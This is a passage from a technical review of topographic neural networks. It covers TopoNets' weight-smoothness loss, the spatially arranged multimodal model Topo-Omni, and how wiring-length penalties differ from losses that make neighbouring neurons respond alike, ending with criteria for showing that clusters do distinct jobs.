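1. Arrange the layer's neurons on a sheet that is as close to square as possible, and attach to each neuron the list of its incoming weights.
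2. Blur the sheet by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again.
3. Measure how closely the original sheet matches the blurred one.

The formula for the third step is

smoothness loss = −(1/N) × sum over i of [ Cᵢ · C′ᵢ / (‖Cᵢ‖ × ‖C′ᵢ‖) ],

where C is the original sheet and C′ the blurred one. The bracket is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The paper does not define i. Its description of a comparison across the sheet's maps suggests that each Cᵢ is one map, containing the weights from a single input to every neuron on the sheet.

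Suppose one input has weights of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1 to six neurons in a row. A simplified blur that replaces each weight with the average of its group of three leaves the weights unchanged, so the cosine similarity between the original and blurred weights is 1 and the loss is −1. If the weights instead alternate between 1 and −1, the group averages are 1/3 and −1/3, so the cosine similarity falls to 0.33 and the loss rises to −0.33.

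Training minimises the task loss plus τ times the smoothness loss. Without the minus sign in the smoothness formula, training would make the weights as rough as possible. Multiplying a whole map by a positive number does not change the smoothness loss, so unlike L1, this loss does not favour small weights. It also does not measure connection length.

In the language models, Deb and colleagues applied the loss to the hidden neurons of the feedforward blocks. Each of these neurons belongs to a single block rather than to the residual stream, so a layer cannot satisfy the loss just by passing on an earlier layer's map, and the sheets need no shuffling. In the convolutional networks, each position on the sheet holds a whole filter, so the map shows which filters are alike but not where in the image they apply.

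### Accuracy in five kinds of network

Deb and colleagues trained two small language models and scored them on BLiMP. They also trained three kinds of vision model on ImageNet: ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-50, and ViT-b32, a transformer for images.

| Network | Values of τ | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.5 to 50 | 7% below the ordinary version with the loss in every convolutional layer of its main blocks; 3% below with the loss in eight places |
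| ResNet-50 | 1 and 30 | At τ = 1, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-18 |
| ViT-b32 | 10 | Above the topographic ResNet-18s with similar smoothness |
| GPT-Neo-125M, Wikipedia text | 1 to 50 | Comparable to the ordinary version |
| NanoGPT, 10 billion tokens of web text | 0.5 to 50 | Close to the ordinary version, with small drops as τ rises |

The eight-place version of ResNet-18 was made to match the TDANN, which also applies its loss in eight places. The 3% drop that *TDSNNs* quotes for TopoNets comes from this lighter version. Deb and colleagues give the TDANN's drop as 6% in the main text and 5% in the appendix, while the medians from Margalit and colleagues differ by 4.6 percentage points. TopoNets still have the smaller drop, but the comparison isn't exact because the two networks learned different tasks.

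At τ = 50, the ResNet-18 lost 25%, which Deb and colleagues compare with a 41% loss for Qian and colleagues' networks with lateral connections. The ResNet-50 only matched an ordinary ResNet-18, so the smoothness loss cancelled the benefit of using a larger network.

The language results look better, but BLiMP tests only grammatical judgements, and TopoLM's results show that a spatial loss can raise scores on some tests while lowering them on others. Deb and colleagues also trained NanoGPTs on between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and the drop in BLiMP scores did not seem to grow with more text. All of these language models have about 125 million parameters. The researchers expect no difficulty with larger ones but leave testing them to future work.

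### Fewer dimensions and easier compression

Like the TDANN's loss, the smoothness loss reduces effective dimensionality, which is

(sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²),

where each λ is the variance of one independent pattern of activity. Three patterns with variances of 1 give a score of 3. If one variance rises to 4, the score falls to 2, because one pattern now dominates.

This reduction in dimensionality could be a side effect of lower performance, so Deb and colleagues tested how strongly dimensionality correlated with smoothness and with performance. The correlations with smoothness were −0.85 in vision models and −0.96 in language models. The correlations with performance were 0.64 and 0.37, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that spatial order, rather than poor performance, lowers dimensionality.

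The evidence favours that explanation but doesn't settle it. Each comparison includes fewer than a dozen networks, and the correlation with performance in the vision models narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). In GPT-Neo, dimensionality rose as τ went from 0 to 1 and fell only at higher values. Raising τ in the vision models also changes both smoothness and performance, which makes their effects hard to separate.

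Deb and colleagues next tested how well the networks perform after compression. In the first test, they zeroed the smallest weights, up to 80% of the total. The topographic versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and GPT-Neo lost less performance than the ordinary versions. This agrees with Truong and Hasson's finding that a loss on weight similarity consistently made networks more robust to changes in their weights, while a loss on activation similarity did not.

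The second test shrank each feedforward sheet, computed outputs at the remaining positions, and enlarged the result to the original size. These layers hold less than a quarter of GPT-Neo's parameters, so removing 80% of their weights reduced the model by 19%, from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. Strongly topographic models kept most of their performance. According to the TopoNets project page, NanoGPTs showed no significant drop in performance with 20% of the parameters left in these layers.

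This result follows quite directly from the training. The smoothness loss rewards sheets that look the same after shrinking and enlarging, and compression applies nearly the same operation. The compression test is milder, keeping one position in five, while the blur in training keeps one in nine. The saving is real, but it does not show that topographic networks use their parameters better in general. A natural test of that would be a comparison with an ordinary network that had narrower feedforward blocks from the start. Deb and colleagues compare only with full-width networks compressed in the same way.

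A model can also tolerate compression without being modular. If neighbouring units have nearly the same weights, a few can replace many, but this similarity does not give each region a separate function.

### Selective clusters without a causal test

Deb and colleagues looked for clusters of neurons in GPT-Neo that use similar amounts of context. They swapped words at different distances and measured how much each neuron's response changed. Some clusters depended mainly on a few nearby words, others on longer stretches of text, and a third kind fitted neither description. Recordings from human language areas also show neurons that use shorter and longer spans of context, but the researchers did not directly compare the model's layout with the brain's, and they call for more precise comparisons.

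Much of the other evidence from brain comparisons reveals little about spatial layout. Brain-Score fits a weighted sum of the model's activations to brain recordings without using the neurons' positions, so shuffling the positions on TopoLM's sheets after training would leave its score of 0.78 unchanged. In the TopoNets vision tests, a topographic ResNet-18 predicted recordings better than the TDANN in all four visual areas, but the ordinary ResNet-18 scored higher than the topographic one in the inferior temporal cortex (0.595 against 0.572).

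Binhuraib and colleagues scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences and searched for patterns of activity that varied together in the brain and in the Topoformer. The two strongest patterns generally also matched on sentences left out of the search. An ordinary transformer also aligned with the brain, so the Topoformer's spatial layout helped the researchers map the patterns but did not produce the match.

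None of the three papers bases its claims on silencing a cluster in a language model, but researchers have silenced selected neurons in models without a spatial layout. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used the neuroscientists' method to locate language-selective neurons in 18 language models. Silencing these neurons severely damaged performance on language tasks, while silencing random ones did not. Selective neurons can therefore matter to a model even when they are scattered.

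The same experiment on TopoLM could show whether position adds anything. Silencing one language cluster at a time would show whether each has its own role or the others can compensate for its loss. It seems quite possible that they can, because most of the clusters respond similarly to the four kinds of word string. Activation patching, which one study has applied to a network with a weight-smoothness loss, could also test this.

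## Adding a spatial layout to a pretrained multimodal model

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues added a spatial layout to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model trained by others that answers questions about text, images, sound and video. They fine-tuned it on a small new dataset and called the result Topo-Omni. It has about three billion parameters, compared with roughly 125 million for TopoLM. The researchers also disrupted some of Topo-Omni's clusters to see which abilities suffered.

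### One sheet for three components

The 32-layer vision encoder turns video frames into vectors, and the 32-layer audio encoder does the same for sound. A 36-layer language module combines these vectors with text and writes the answer. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) calls this module the Thinker. The original model also has a Talker, which produces speech, but Topo-Omni's sheet does not include it.

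Topo-Omni arranges the neurons of each layer in a rectangle and joins the rectangles in layer order to form one long sheet per component, whereas TopoLM keeps its layers on separate sheets. The vision and audio sheets lie side by side, with the language sheet above them. Each of the 100 layers has one neuron per entry in its activation vector, but the paper does not give the total number of neurons.

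A neighbourhood on this sheet can cross from one layer to the next, or from vision to audio. The researchers present this as an advance over separate sheets, where clusters cannot span several layers or senses. However, they do not compare Topo-Omni with a version on separate sheets, and they leave the boundaries between components to future work, so it is unclear how much the joined layout contributes to any of the results.

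With the joined sheet, maps can again be copied from layer to layer, a problem that TopoLM's designers addressed by shuffling positions. Topo-Omni's methods section describes no shuffling, and all the layers in a component start in almost the same order, so some of Topo-Omni's maps may repeat across layers.

### A projection that the model can undo

After each layer, Topo-Omni moves the activation vector onto the sheet and back again:

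sheet activations = W × activation vector

vector passed to the next layer = W⁺ × sheet activations.

Each layer has its own W, a square matrix of trainable weights. W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, and undoes it exactly as long as W loses no information. W starts training as the identity matrix plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, so each neuron on the sheet is at first almost a copy of one entry in the original vector.

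Training can then change W a great deal without changing what the model computes. Suppose two entries, x₁ and x₂, are uncorrelated and vary equally, and W turns them into two neighbouring neurons on the sheet:

s₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and s₂ = 0.5x₁ + x₂.

These neurons have a correlation of 0.8. W⁺ then recovers the original values, since (4s₁ − 2s₂)/3 = x₁ and (4s₂ − 2s₁)/3 = x₂. The next layer therefore receives the same numbers as before, although neighbours on the sheet now respond similarly.

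A swap is the special case in which W only reorders the entries. In general, W can also mix them, so a neuron on the sheet may not correspond to any single neuron in the original model. Mixing is an easy way to produce smooth maps during training, and it is not available in TopoLM, for example.

### Keeping the old answers while smoothing the sheet

Fine-tuning minimises

total loss = task loss + 20 × activation-similarity loss.

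The second term, which AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues call a spatial smoothness loss, has the same halved form as in TopoLM. They average each neuron's activation over two-second windows, the interval between brain scans in the human data, and correlate the neurons' responses across all the windows and videos in a batch. The distance between two neurons on the sheet is the number of horizontal or vertical steps between them, whichever is larger. Each training step averages the loss over 100 randomly placed neighbourhoods.

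For the task loss, the researchers had the unmodified model answer a question, such as what was happening, about each of 4,364 videos from a public collection. They then trained Topo-Omni to reproduce those answers. This method, called self-distillation because the model learns from its own earlier outputs, keeps the model close to its starting point without category labels or brain data. It most directly preserves the ability to describe videos, and it gives less protection to abilities that these descriptions rarely use, such as arithmetic.

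### How selective the clusters are

The researchers looked for selective regions using localizers, sets of stimuli that neuroscientists use to find the corresponding regions in people. The face localizer, for example, compares clips of faces with clips of objects. The researchers fed text directly into the language module for the three cognitive localizers.

They report the strength of each preference as d′, which is normally the difference between two average responses divided by the typical spread of the responses. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, d′ can be converted into the chance that a random response to the preferred kind of stimulus is higher than a random response to the other kind. The last column shows this chance, where 50% means no preference.

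| Region | Preferred stimuli | Neurons | d′ | Chance of a higher response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Faces over other categories | 339 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Scenes | Scenes over other categories | 353 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Bodies | Bodies over other categories | 309 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Written words | Words over other categories | 261 | 0.19 | 55% |
| Objects | Objects over other categories | 301 | 0.14 | 54% |
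| Speech | Other conditions over scrambled speech | 340 | 0.19 | 55% |
| Language | Sentences over made-up words | 622 | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple demand | Arithmetic over questions about stories | 586 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs over outdated photographs | 598 | 0.15 | 54% |

Only the language region has a strong preference. The multiple demand region is named after a human brain network that becomes active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Its preference in the model could partly reflect numbers and mathematical wording, because the comparison is between arithmetic and stories. The theory of mind comparison is better controlled, because both kinds of question are about an outdated representation and only one involves somebody's beliefs. However, its effect is among the weakest. In a separate analysis, no neuron passed the theory of mind localizer at the 0.001 significance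 threshold used for the other localizers, so the researchers relaxed the threshold to 0.05.

All nine differences are highly significant in the paper's tests, but those tests treat each neuron as an independent measurement. The spatial loss trains neighbouring neurons to respond alike, so 339 neurons in a few clusters provide much less evidence than 339 independent neurons would.

The researchers also compared each region's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus with those in brain scans of six people. The correlations were 0.88 for faces, 0.89 for objects and 0.69 for speech. For scenes and written words they were 0.63 and 0.61, just short of statistical significance. The paper's average of 0.75 for the visual regions leaves out bodies, where the correlation was only 0.38. Including bodies lowers the average to 0.68.

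Some of the boundaries also come from the analysis, because the researchers searched for visual regions only in the vision encoder, as human studies search only in the visual system. Without that restriction, neurons selective for visual categories also appear in the language module.

The model also developed smooth maps of position in the visual field and of sound frequency. The visual maps had no clear pinwheels and, unlike in the brain, later layers did not prefer positions further from the centre. The frequency map was smooth locally but had no overall gradient from low to high.

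### Mostly a rearrangement

To isolate the effect of the spatial loss, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data without it. This version had about as many selective neurons, with preferences of similar strength, but the neurons were scattered over the sheet instead of forming the large continuous clusters seen with the spatial loss.

The researchers measured this with island Moran's I, which applies Moran's I separately within each connected group of selective neurons. It was higher with the spatial loss for every localizer, but the gain was much larger for the visual and auditory localizers than for language, multiple demand and theory of mind. The researchers suggest that the gains differed because they trained the sheet on video and sound but tested the cognitive regions with text. Repeating the fine-tuning with text included would be a simple way to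 check.

For human voices, the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply 79 connected groups with the spatial loss and 418 without it. The researchers blurred both maps to imitate a brain scanner, and they attribute most of the small groups in the model without the spatial loss to this blur. Within its groups, Topo-Omni was about as clustered as the human voice regions.

The spatial loss hardly changed the response profiles. Across the six visual and auditory regions, the average rank correlation with the human profiles was 0.51 with the loss and 0.49 without it. Topo-Omni matched better for faces, scenes and objects, while the version without the loss matched better for written words, bodies and speech. The loss therefore seems to cluster preferences that Qwen2.5-Omni already had rather than make the model more selective overall.

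"Rearranging" is a slight simplification, because the projection can mix entries as well as reorder them. Two further experiments could tell these apart. The first would take the model without the spatial loss and swap its neurons on the sheet until similar ones are neighbours. If this produced equally good clusters, reordering alone would be enough. The second would freeze all the original weights and train only W. The model's answers could not change, so any new clusters would come only from a different view of the same computation.

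### Little cost, on tests that hardly depend on layout

The table compares Topo-Omni with the original model and with the version fine-tuned without the spatial loss. OmniBench questions require using an image, a sound and text together. The brain scores measure how well a weighted sum of selective neurons' activations predicts eight people's brain responses to photographs. The scores are corrected for noise in the scans, so a perfect prediction would score 1.

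| Measure | Topo-Omni | Without the spatial loss | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniBench, overall | 43.78% | 43.70% | 43.35% |
| OmniBench, music | 52.83% | 53.77% | 52.83% |
| OmniBench, speech | 43.58% | 43.84% | 43.06% |
| OmniBench, sound events | 40.75% | 39.25% | 40.38% |
| Brain score, a face region (FFA-1) | 0.742 | 0.740 | 0.738 |
| Brain score, a scene region (PPA) | 0.821 | 0.820 | 0.821 |
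| Brain score, a body region (EBA) | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| Brain score, a word region (OWFA) | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.598 |

None of the OmniBench differences is significant, and Topo-Omni's overall lead over the version without the spatial loss is about one question in 1,250. Of the 12 brain regions tested, only the word region in the last row differs significantly from the baselines, and by at most 0.005.

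This is a smaller drop in performance than in the TDANN and TopoLM, which researchers trained from scratch. The projection probably explains much of the difference, because it lets training smooth the sheet while passing nearly the same vectors from layer to layer. Self-distillation also discourages larger changes. But OmniBench is the only test of ability in the comparison, and it would not reveal damage to skills such as mathematics or writing.

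The brain scores are a weak test of whether the layout does harm, because a weighted sum can undo much of the mixing that W introduces and does not depend on position.

The paper's search for new brain regions also doesn't depend on the neurons' positions. The researchers grouped short video segments by meaning, using vectors from a different model, and kept splitting the groups as long as this made Topo-Omni's neurons respond more distinctively. They measured this by the median preference over all neurons on the sheet, so shuffling the neurons' positions would give the same groups. Two groups, animals and natural landscapes, matched activity in the prefrontal cortex of 83 people who had watched the videos. But all 135 animal segments came from one video and all 105 landscape segments from another, so the brain activity could reflect something else about those videos, such as their soundtracks.

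### Pushing the model towards or away from faces

To test whether the model uses its visual regions, the researchers intervened on them. For each category, they took every neuron's average activation for that category and subtracted its average for all other categories. They drove a region by adding these differences to the activations of its most selective neurons, whatever image the model was given, and suppressed it by subtracting them. Because all activations pass through the sheet, the change affects everything the model computes afterwards.

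The share of selective neurons ranged from 5% to 30% in the driving experiments, while the suppression experiments used the top 10%. The researchers ran both sets of experiments on stimuli they had not used to choose the neurons.

| Neurons changed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face neurons, driven | How often the model reports a face | Almost always, once 15% of them are driven |
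| Body, scene or object neurons, driven | How often it reports that category | Rises, but much less |
| Face neurons, suppressed | Accuracy on faces | Falls to near zero |
| Face neurons, suppressed | Accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects | Largely preserved |
| Body, scene or object neurons, suppressed | Accuracy on faces | Falls only modestly |

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues conclude that the face neurons are both necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. The results do show that these neurons strongly influence whether the model answers "face", and that suppressing neurons chosen in the same way for other categories does not have the same effect. This is more direct evidence than the language papers in the previous section give for their clusters.

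The researchers' suppression method makes the conclusion less certain. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 2 for faces and 1 for everything else. Suppression subtracts the difference, 1, which lowers the averages to 1 and 0. The neuron still distinguishes faces from other things, but it now responds to faces as it used to respond to everything else. Silencing the neuron would instead set both values to 0 and remove the distinction.

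Subtracting a constant also preserves any differences in how the neuron responds to different scenes or objects, which silencing would destroy. This may be partly why accuracy on the other categories held up. The near-zero accuracy on faces also seems to show the model being steered away from answering "face" more than losing information about faces. A model that could no longer recognise faces and guessed evenly among four categories would still be right a quarter of the time.

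Suppressing each of four regions and testing each of four categories would give 16 results, but the paper reports only seven. It does not report, for example, whether suppressing the scene neurons damages scene recognition or leaves object recognition intact. It also does not compare these results with the effect of suppressing randomly chosen neurons. The researchers did not intervene on the speech, language, multiple demand or theory of mind regions, so the cluster with by far the strongest preference remains untested.

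The experiments also don't show that the layout matters. The researchers chose the neurons by how selective they were, and they note that this is also possible in models without a layout. Repeating the face experiment on the version fine-tuned without the spatial loss would show whether clustering makes the effects cleaner. It might, because each neuron on Topo-Omni's sheet can combine many entries of the original vector. In the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, such combinations separated two tasks better than individual neurons did.

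To test whether the clusters function as regions, researchers would need to choose which neurons to silence by position alone. They would silence every neuron in a compact face patch, including the less selective ones, and compare the damage with that from silencing patches of the same size elsewhere on the sheet. If silencing the face patch disrupted face recognition and little else, an engineer could use the map to locate and remove an ability.

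## Short wires and similar neighbours are different goals

The losses used to train Topo-Omni, TopoLM and the TDANN encourage neighbouring neurons to respond alike, while brain-inspired modular training penalises long connections. Papers on topographic models often justify the similarity loss as a convenient way to keep wires short. Rathi and colleagues, for example, describe theirs as an efficiently computable proxy for wiring length. But a network can have similar neighbours without short wires, and vice versa.

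### Why similarity might stand in for length

Neurons that respond alike probably draw on the same inputs and send signals to the same places. Suppose these partners have fixed positions on a line. The wiring cost of placing a neuron at position x is then

sum over partners of (|weight| × distance between x and the partner).

This cost is lowest where half of the total absolute weight lies on each side. Two neurons with the same partners and the same absolute weights therefore have the same best position, so a layout with short wires should generally put them close together.

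Lee and DiCarlo add that neurons in the visual cortex tend to respond less similarly the further apart they are. That fits the argument, but it would also be true if similar neurons were near each other for some other reason.

Osindero (2004) explains in *Contrastive Topographic Models* why researchers use similarity between neighbouring neurons as a stand-in for short wiring. To minimise the brain's wiring directly, they would need to know which neurons should connect, and they don't know this without a theory of what the circuit computes. A reasonable alternative is to assume that neurons with similar preferences are tightly connected. This reason is weaker for an artificial network, because all its weights are available and researchers can calculate its wiring cost directly.

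The stand-in also relies on similar responses and shared partners occurring together. The table shows pairs of neurons, each computing a weighted sum of two inputs that have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9.

| Weights of the first neuron | Weights of the second neuron | Inputs in common | Correlation of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | None | 0.9 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Both | 1 |
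| 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | Both | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | Both | −1 |

The units in the first pair respond alike without sharing any connection. The other three pairs have the same absolute weights, so a length penalty treats them the same, even though their responses range from identical to opposite.

Another assumption is that similar neurons are the ones that need short wires between them. If every neuron connects equally often to its own kind and to another kind, sorting the two kinds into separate regions shortens some wires and lengthens others. In *Ocular dominance patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, Chklovskii and Koulakov (1999) found that, for neurons that respond mainly to the left or the right eye, whether separate regions save wire depends on the numbers of connections. In *Orientation preference patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001) showed that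 breaks in an otherwise smooth map of preferred orientations, such as pinwheels, reduce the length of connections under some connection rules.

### A smooth map with long wires

Six neurons sit in a row at positions 0 to 5, with two unrelated inputs below them, one under each end. The three neurons on the left copy the right-hand input, and the three on the right copy the left-hand input, all with weights of 1. The map is orderly, with two compact groups of identical neurons, and its activation-similarity loss is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 2. But every connection crosses the middle, and the horizontal lengths add up to 24.

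Reversing the row puts each group above its own input and cuts the total to 6. The distance between any two neurons in the row stays the same, so the activation-similarity loss is still 0.32. A weight-smoothness loss does not change either, because every neuron keeps the same neighbours. Both losses compare neurons within a sheet, and neither depends on how that sheet lines up with the layer below.

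This problem also affects TopoLM, which shuffles positions so that its layers don't all copy one map. Each entry of the residual stream therefore has an unrelated position on each sheet, so we can't infer distances between layers from smooth maps. Margalit and colleagues' fibre estimate leaves out the network's weights, so it can't establish whether smooth maps come with short wires.

### Short wires with unlike neighbours

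Now suppose the six neurons form three pairs. In each pair, neuron A responds to a stimulus and suppresses neuron B, which is otherwise active. The three A neurons respond alike, as do the three B neurons, and A and B respond in exactly opposite ways. The stimulus reaches every A neuron directly, with no length penalty, as in the recurrent networks whose input connections are exempt. The penalty therefore applies only to the three connections between partners, each with an absolute weight of 1.

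| Order of the row | Wiring cost | Activation-similarity loss |
|---|---|---|
| A A A B B B | 9 | 0.32 |
| A B A B A B | 3 | 1.37 |

The two penalties favour opposite layouts. Sorting the neurons by response triples the wiring cost, and placing connected neurons side by side gives every neuron neighbours with the opposite response.

Some brains have mixed layouts too. In the visual cortex of mice, neurons with different preferred orientations are mixed together in a "salt-and-pepper" layout. According to *Visual cortical areas of the mouse*, wiring minimisation predicts that such a layout accompanies connections that don't depend on preferred orientation. The number of neurons may also matter. The Max Planck Society's *Cell number determines structure of neural maps* describes two models in which unstructured maps became structured as neurons were added.

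### What each loss leaves free

A length penalty doesn't constrain the units' responses. The activation-similarity loss constrains responses to a particular batch of data, but allows connections of any number, size and length that produce the required responses. Its result can depend on the data. If the two inputs in the first table stopped varying together, the first pair's correlation of 0.9 would disappear even if the weights stayed the same. A weight-smoothness loss avoids this dependence, but it compares only incoming weights, so two neighbours can send their signals to entirely different places.

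A network can easily lower a similarity loss by making its neurons redundant. If six neurons in a row carry six unrelated signals, the loss stays at about 1 however they are ordered. If training replaces these with two signals and three copies of each, the loss can fall to 0.32, but the layer then carries only two independent signals. The drop in effective dimensionality in the TDANN and in TopoNets is consistent with this, although neighbours can also become similar by carrying overlapping signals that aren't exact copies.

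Copying a neuron increases the length penalty. Take a ReLU neuron with one incoming and one outgoing connection, both of length 1 and weight 1, for a wiring cost of 2. If three copies split its output equally, the wiring cost rises to about 3.5 even with the weights that minimise it, since each copy needs its own wires. Osindero makes the related point that models that map similar features to nearby places approximately minimise wiring only if they must also cover a diverse range of features. In a trained network, the task loss has to supply that diversity.

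### A vision model that penalises length directly

In *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022) tested whether category maps form when the penalty contains no measure of similarity. They call their model an Interactive Topographic Network.

A standard ResNet-50, trained on faces, objects and scenes and then frozen, turns each image into features. The features pass through three layers that represent the posterior, central and anterior parts of the inferior temporal cortex. Each layer has a 32-by-32 sheet of excitatory neurons and another of inhibitory neurons, with recurrent connections within the layer. The last layer feeds 300 outputs, one for each of 100 faces, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene.

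The penalty on a connection of length D and weight w is

D² × w² / (1 + w²).

Doubling a connection's length quadruples its penalty. The factor that depends on the weight rises from 0.5 at a weight of 1 to 0.9 at a weight of 3 and levels off at 1, so the penalty on a connection of length D never exceeds D², however strong the connection is. Like the squared penalty in Sevenster and colleagues' networks, this one tends to leave long connections weak instead of removing them. Jacobs and Jordan's original penalty had a similar form but rose much more steeply with distance.

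The researchers also restricted the signs of the weights. Like most biological neurons, each model neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. Only excitatory neurons send signals to the next layer, so every weight between layers is positive.

After training, the model identified 86.4% of faces, 81.8% of objects and 65.9% of scenes. Neurons selective for each of these domains formed clusters in roughly matching places in successive layers. The correlation between neurons' responses fell smoothly with the distance between them, even when only images of objects were considered. No term in the loss rewarded neighbouring neurons for responding similarly, so under the right conditions short wiring can produce the similarity that topographic models reward directly.

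### Which ingredients the maps needed

Blauch and colleagues then removed constraints in different combinations to make seven architectures, and trained each at a range of penalty strengths. To compare the architectures fairly, they chose the strength that produced the most orderly map for each one.

The length penalty alone produced only weak maps. Separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons helped somewhat. Restricting the connections between layers to positive weights made the maps as orderly as the full model's, with or without separate inhibitory neurons. The recurrent connections were not necessary for the maps, but removing them lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points.

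The pairs in the first table suggest why the signs of the weights matter so much. A length penalty makes neighbours share inputs, but if weights can be positive or negative, two neurons that share inputs may respond alike, differently or in opposite ways. With positive weights only, the last two pairs cannot occur, and neighbours that share inputs will usually rise and fall together. Binhuraib and colleagues had to start Topoformer's local output weights at large positive values, and they compare these weights to the excitatory connections between brain areas.

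Something must also stop all the neurons from becoming alike. Blauch and colleagues credit layer normalisation with this, because it lets some neurons be strongly active only if others are less active. Most versions without it were too unstable to train, and the rest had weaker maps.

The weak maps without sign constraints seem to conflict with *Growing Brains*, where a length penalty and swaps grouped neurons by function without them. The papers used different measures, which may explain the difference. *Growing Brains* grouped neurons by task variance, which is the same for two neurons with exactly opposite responses, whereas Blauch and colleagues measured the correlation between responses. A length penalty may therefore bring together neurons that take part in the same tasks without making them respond alike.

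Strengthening the penalty did not always shorten the wires. The researchers measured the average squared length of the strongest 1% of connections, ignoring their weights. It fell as the penalty strength λ rose to 0.1, then levelled off and began to rise, even though the penalised cost kept falling. They suggest that training was by then shrinking weak long-range weights and using the edges of the sheet less. The manuscript gives the main model's λ as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, so it is unclear whether the model lies before or after this turning point.

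The clusters were specialised but not separate modules. Silencing a circular patch of 20% of the last layer's excitatory neurons, centred on the peak of selectivity for one domain, damaged recognition in that domain most but also significantly impaired the other two. Silencing the most selective neurons regardless of position had similar effects, so the overlap was not just a result of the patch's shape.

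### Arranging the features afterwards

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, obtained category maps from an AlexNet already trained to classify images, without retraining it. They recorded the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer for 50,000 photographs and fitted a self-organising map, a 20-by-20 sheet of new neurons, to those activations. Each map neuron has a list of 4,096 numbers that describes its preferred combination of features. These lists start spread over the two directions in which the activations vary most. For each photograph, the list closest to the activations moves towards them, and the lists of neighbouring map neurons move towards them by less. Over 100 passes through the photographs, both the neighbourhood and the moves shrink.

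At the start, the neuron closest to the photograph moves 30% of the way towards it, and a neuron ten places away moves about 18% of the way. So neighbours end up with similar preferences, while the competition to be closest spreads the map over the whole range of images.

The finished map had large regions for animals and for inanimate objects, and a second division between things that are big and things that are small in the real world. It also had clusters selective for faces and scenes, with the face cluster inside the animal region, as in the human brain. Distorted images that kept the texture and rough form of the originals, but that people could not recognise, produced almost the same animal and size maps. An untrained AlexNet did not produce this large-scale organisation, so the organisation comes from what the network learned.

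The map also differed from the brain. The human visual cortex has zones for big objects, small objects and animals of any size, while the map separated big animals from small ones. It had a cluster for cars, which the brain lacks, and no distinct cluster for bodies.

This method leaves AlexNet's accuracy intact because it adds 400 neurons without moving any of the original 4,096. The map neurons receive AlexNet's activity but send nothing back, so silencing a face cluster on the map would have no effect on AlexNet's output. Each map neuron also takes input from the whole layer, which is the opposite of short wiring. *Structured interconnectivity optimizes neural geometry for balancing specificity and generalization* starts from a map of this kind and adds sideways connections with lengths based on brain data, so its wiring depends on the map.

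### What training adds to placement

After training, we can rearrange a network's neurons so that similar ones are neighbours, without changing its output, because of permutation symmetry. Lee and DiCarlo say that rearranging neurons is not enough and that the whole network has to train under the spatial cost. They report ten networks trained this way, but no ordinary network whose neurons were rearranged after training.

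Sorting cannot create similarity, so six unrelated signals stay unrelated in any order. It also can't always put all similar neurons next to each other, because a neuron on a square grid has only eight neighbours and may resemble dozens of others. How orderly a map can be therefore depends on the neurons' responses. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* fitted self-organising maps to models of several senses and found orderly maps for vision, touch and hearing, which it contrasts with disordered ones.

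Training with a similarity loss can overcome these limits by changing the responses, but the network may lose accuracy or independent signals. This can be worthwhile in a model of the brain, where the aim is to explain the map. It is harder to justify if the aim is only to find the neurons behind an ability, since sorting a finished network keeps its accuracy and anyone can redo it with another measure of similarity. The comparisons for TopoLM and Topo-Omni did not include a sorted network either.

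Using a length penalty during training is easier to justify than using a similarity loss, because a length penalty can weaken or remove connections between groups. Rearranging the units cannot do that, and the similarity losses contain no term for those connections.

Length penalties do not always make a network sparser. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* gave recurrent networks the neuron positions and number of connections found in two animals, the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis* and the worm *C. elegans*. Because the number of connections was fixed, varying the wiring cost could change which neurons were connected but not how sparse the network was. The table therefore describes the usual effect on networks that start fully connected.

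| Penalty | What it penalises | Data needed besides the task loss | Effect on sparsity | Kind of modularity shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Weight times length | None | Removes many connections when based on absolute weights; squared versions leave many weak ones | Structural, and anatomical in some recurrent networks; functional mainly where the task itself divides |
| Communicability-weighted penalty | Weight times length times communicability | None, but each connection's penalty depends on the whole network | Concentrates weight on fewer connections, mostly because of the length factor | Structural, with similar neurons close together but often carrying several variables |
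| Activation-similarity loss | Mismatch between response correlations and closeness | Activations for a batch of examples | No direct pressure on weights; fewer independent patterns of activity | Spatial clusters of selective neurons; limited evidence of separate functions |
| Weight-smoothness loss | Differences between the incoming weights of neighbours | None | No direct pressure towards zero, but some networks tolerate pruning better | Smooth maps and selective clusters; little evidence of separate functions |

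## Testing whether the modules do distinct jobs

A network can have an orderly map, short wires and strongly selective neurons without any group of neurons doing a job of its own. To show that a spatial penalty has produced a group with a distinct job, researchers would need to establish five things:

1. The neurons in the group are selective for one task or category.
2. They lie closer together than chance would place them.
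3. The network needs them for that task, so silencing the group damages it.
4. The network's other abilities survive when the group is silent.
5. The separation is cleaner than for an equally large and equally well-chosen group in a network trained without the penalty.

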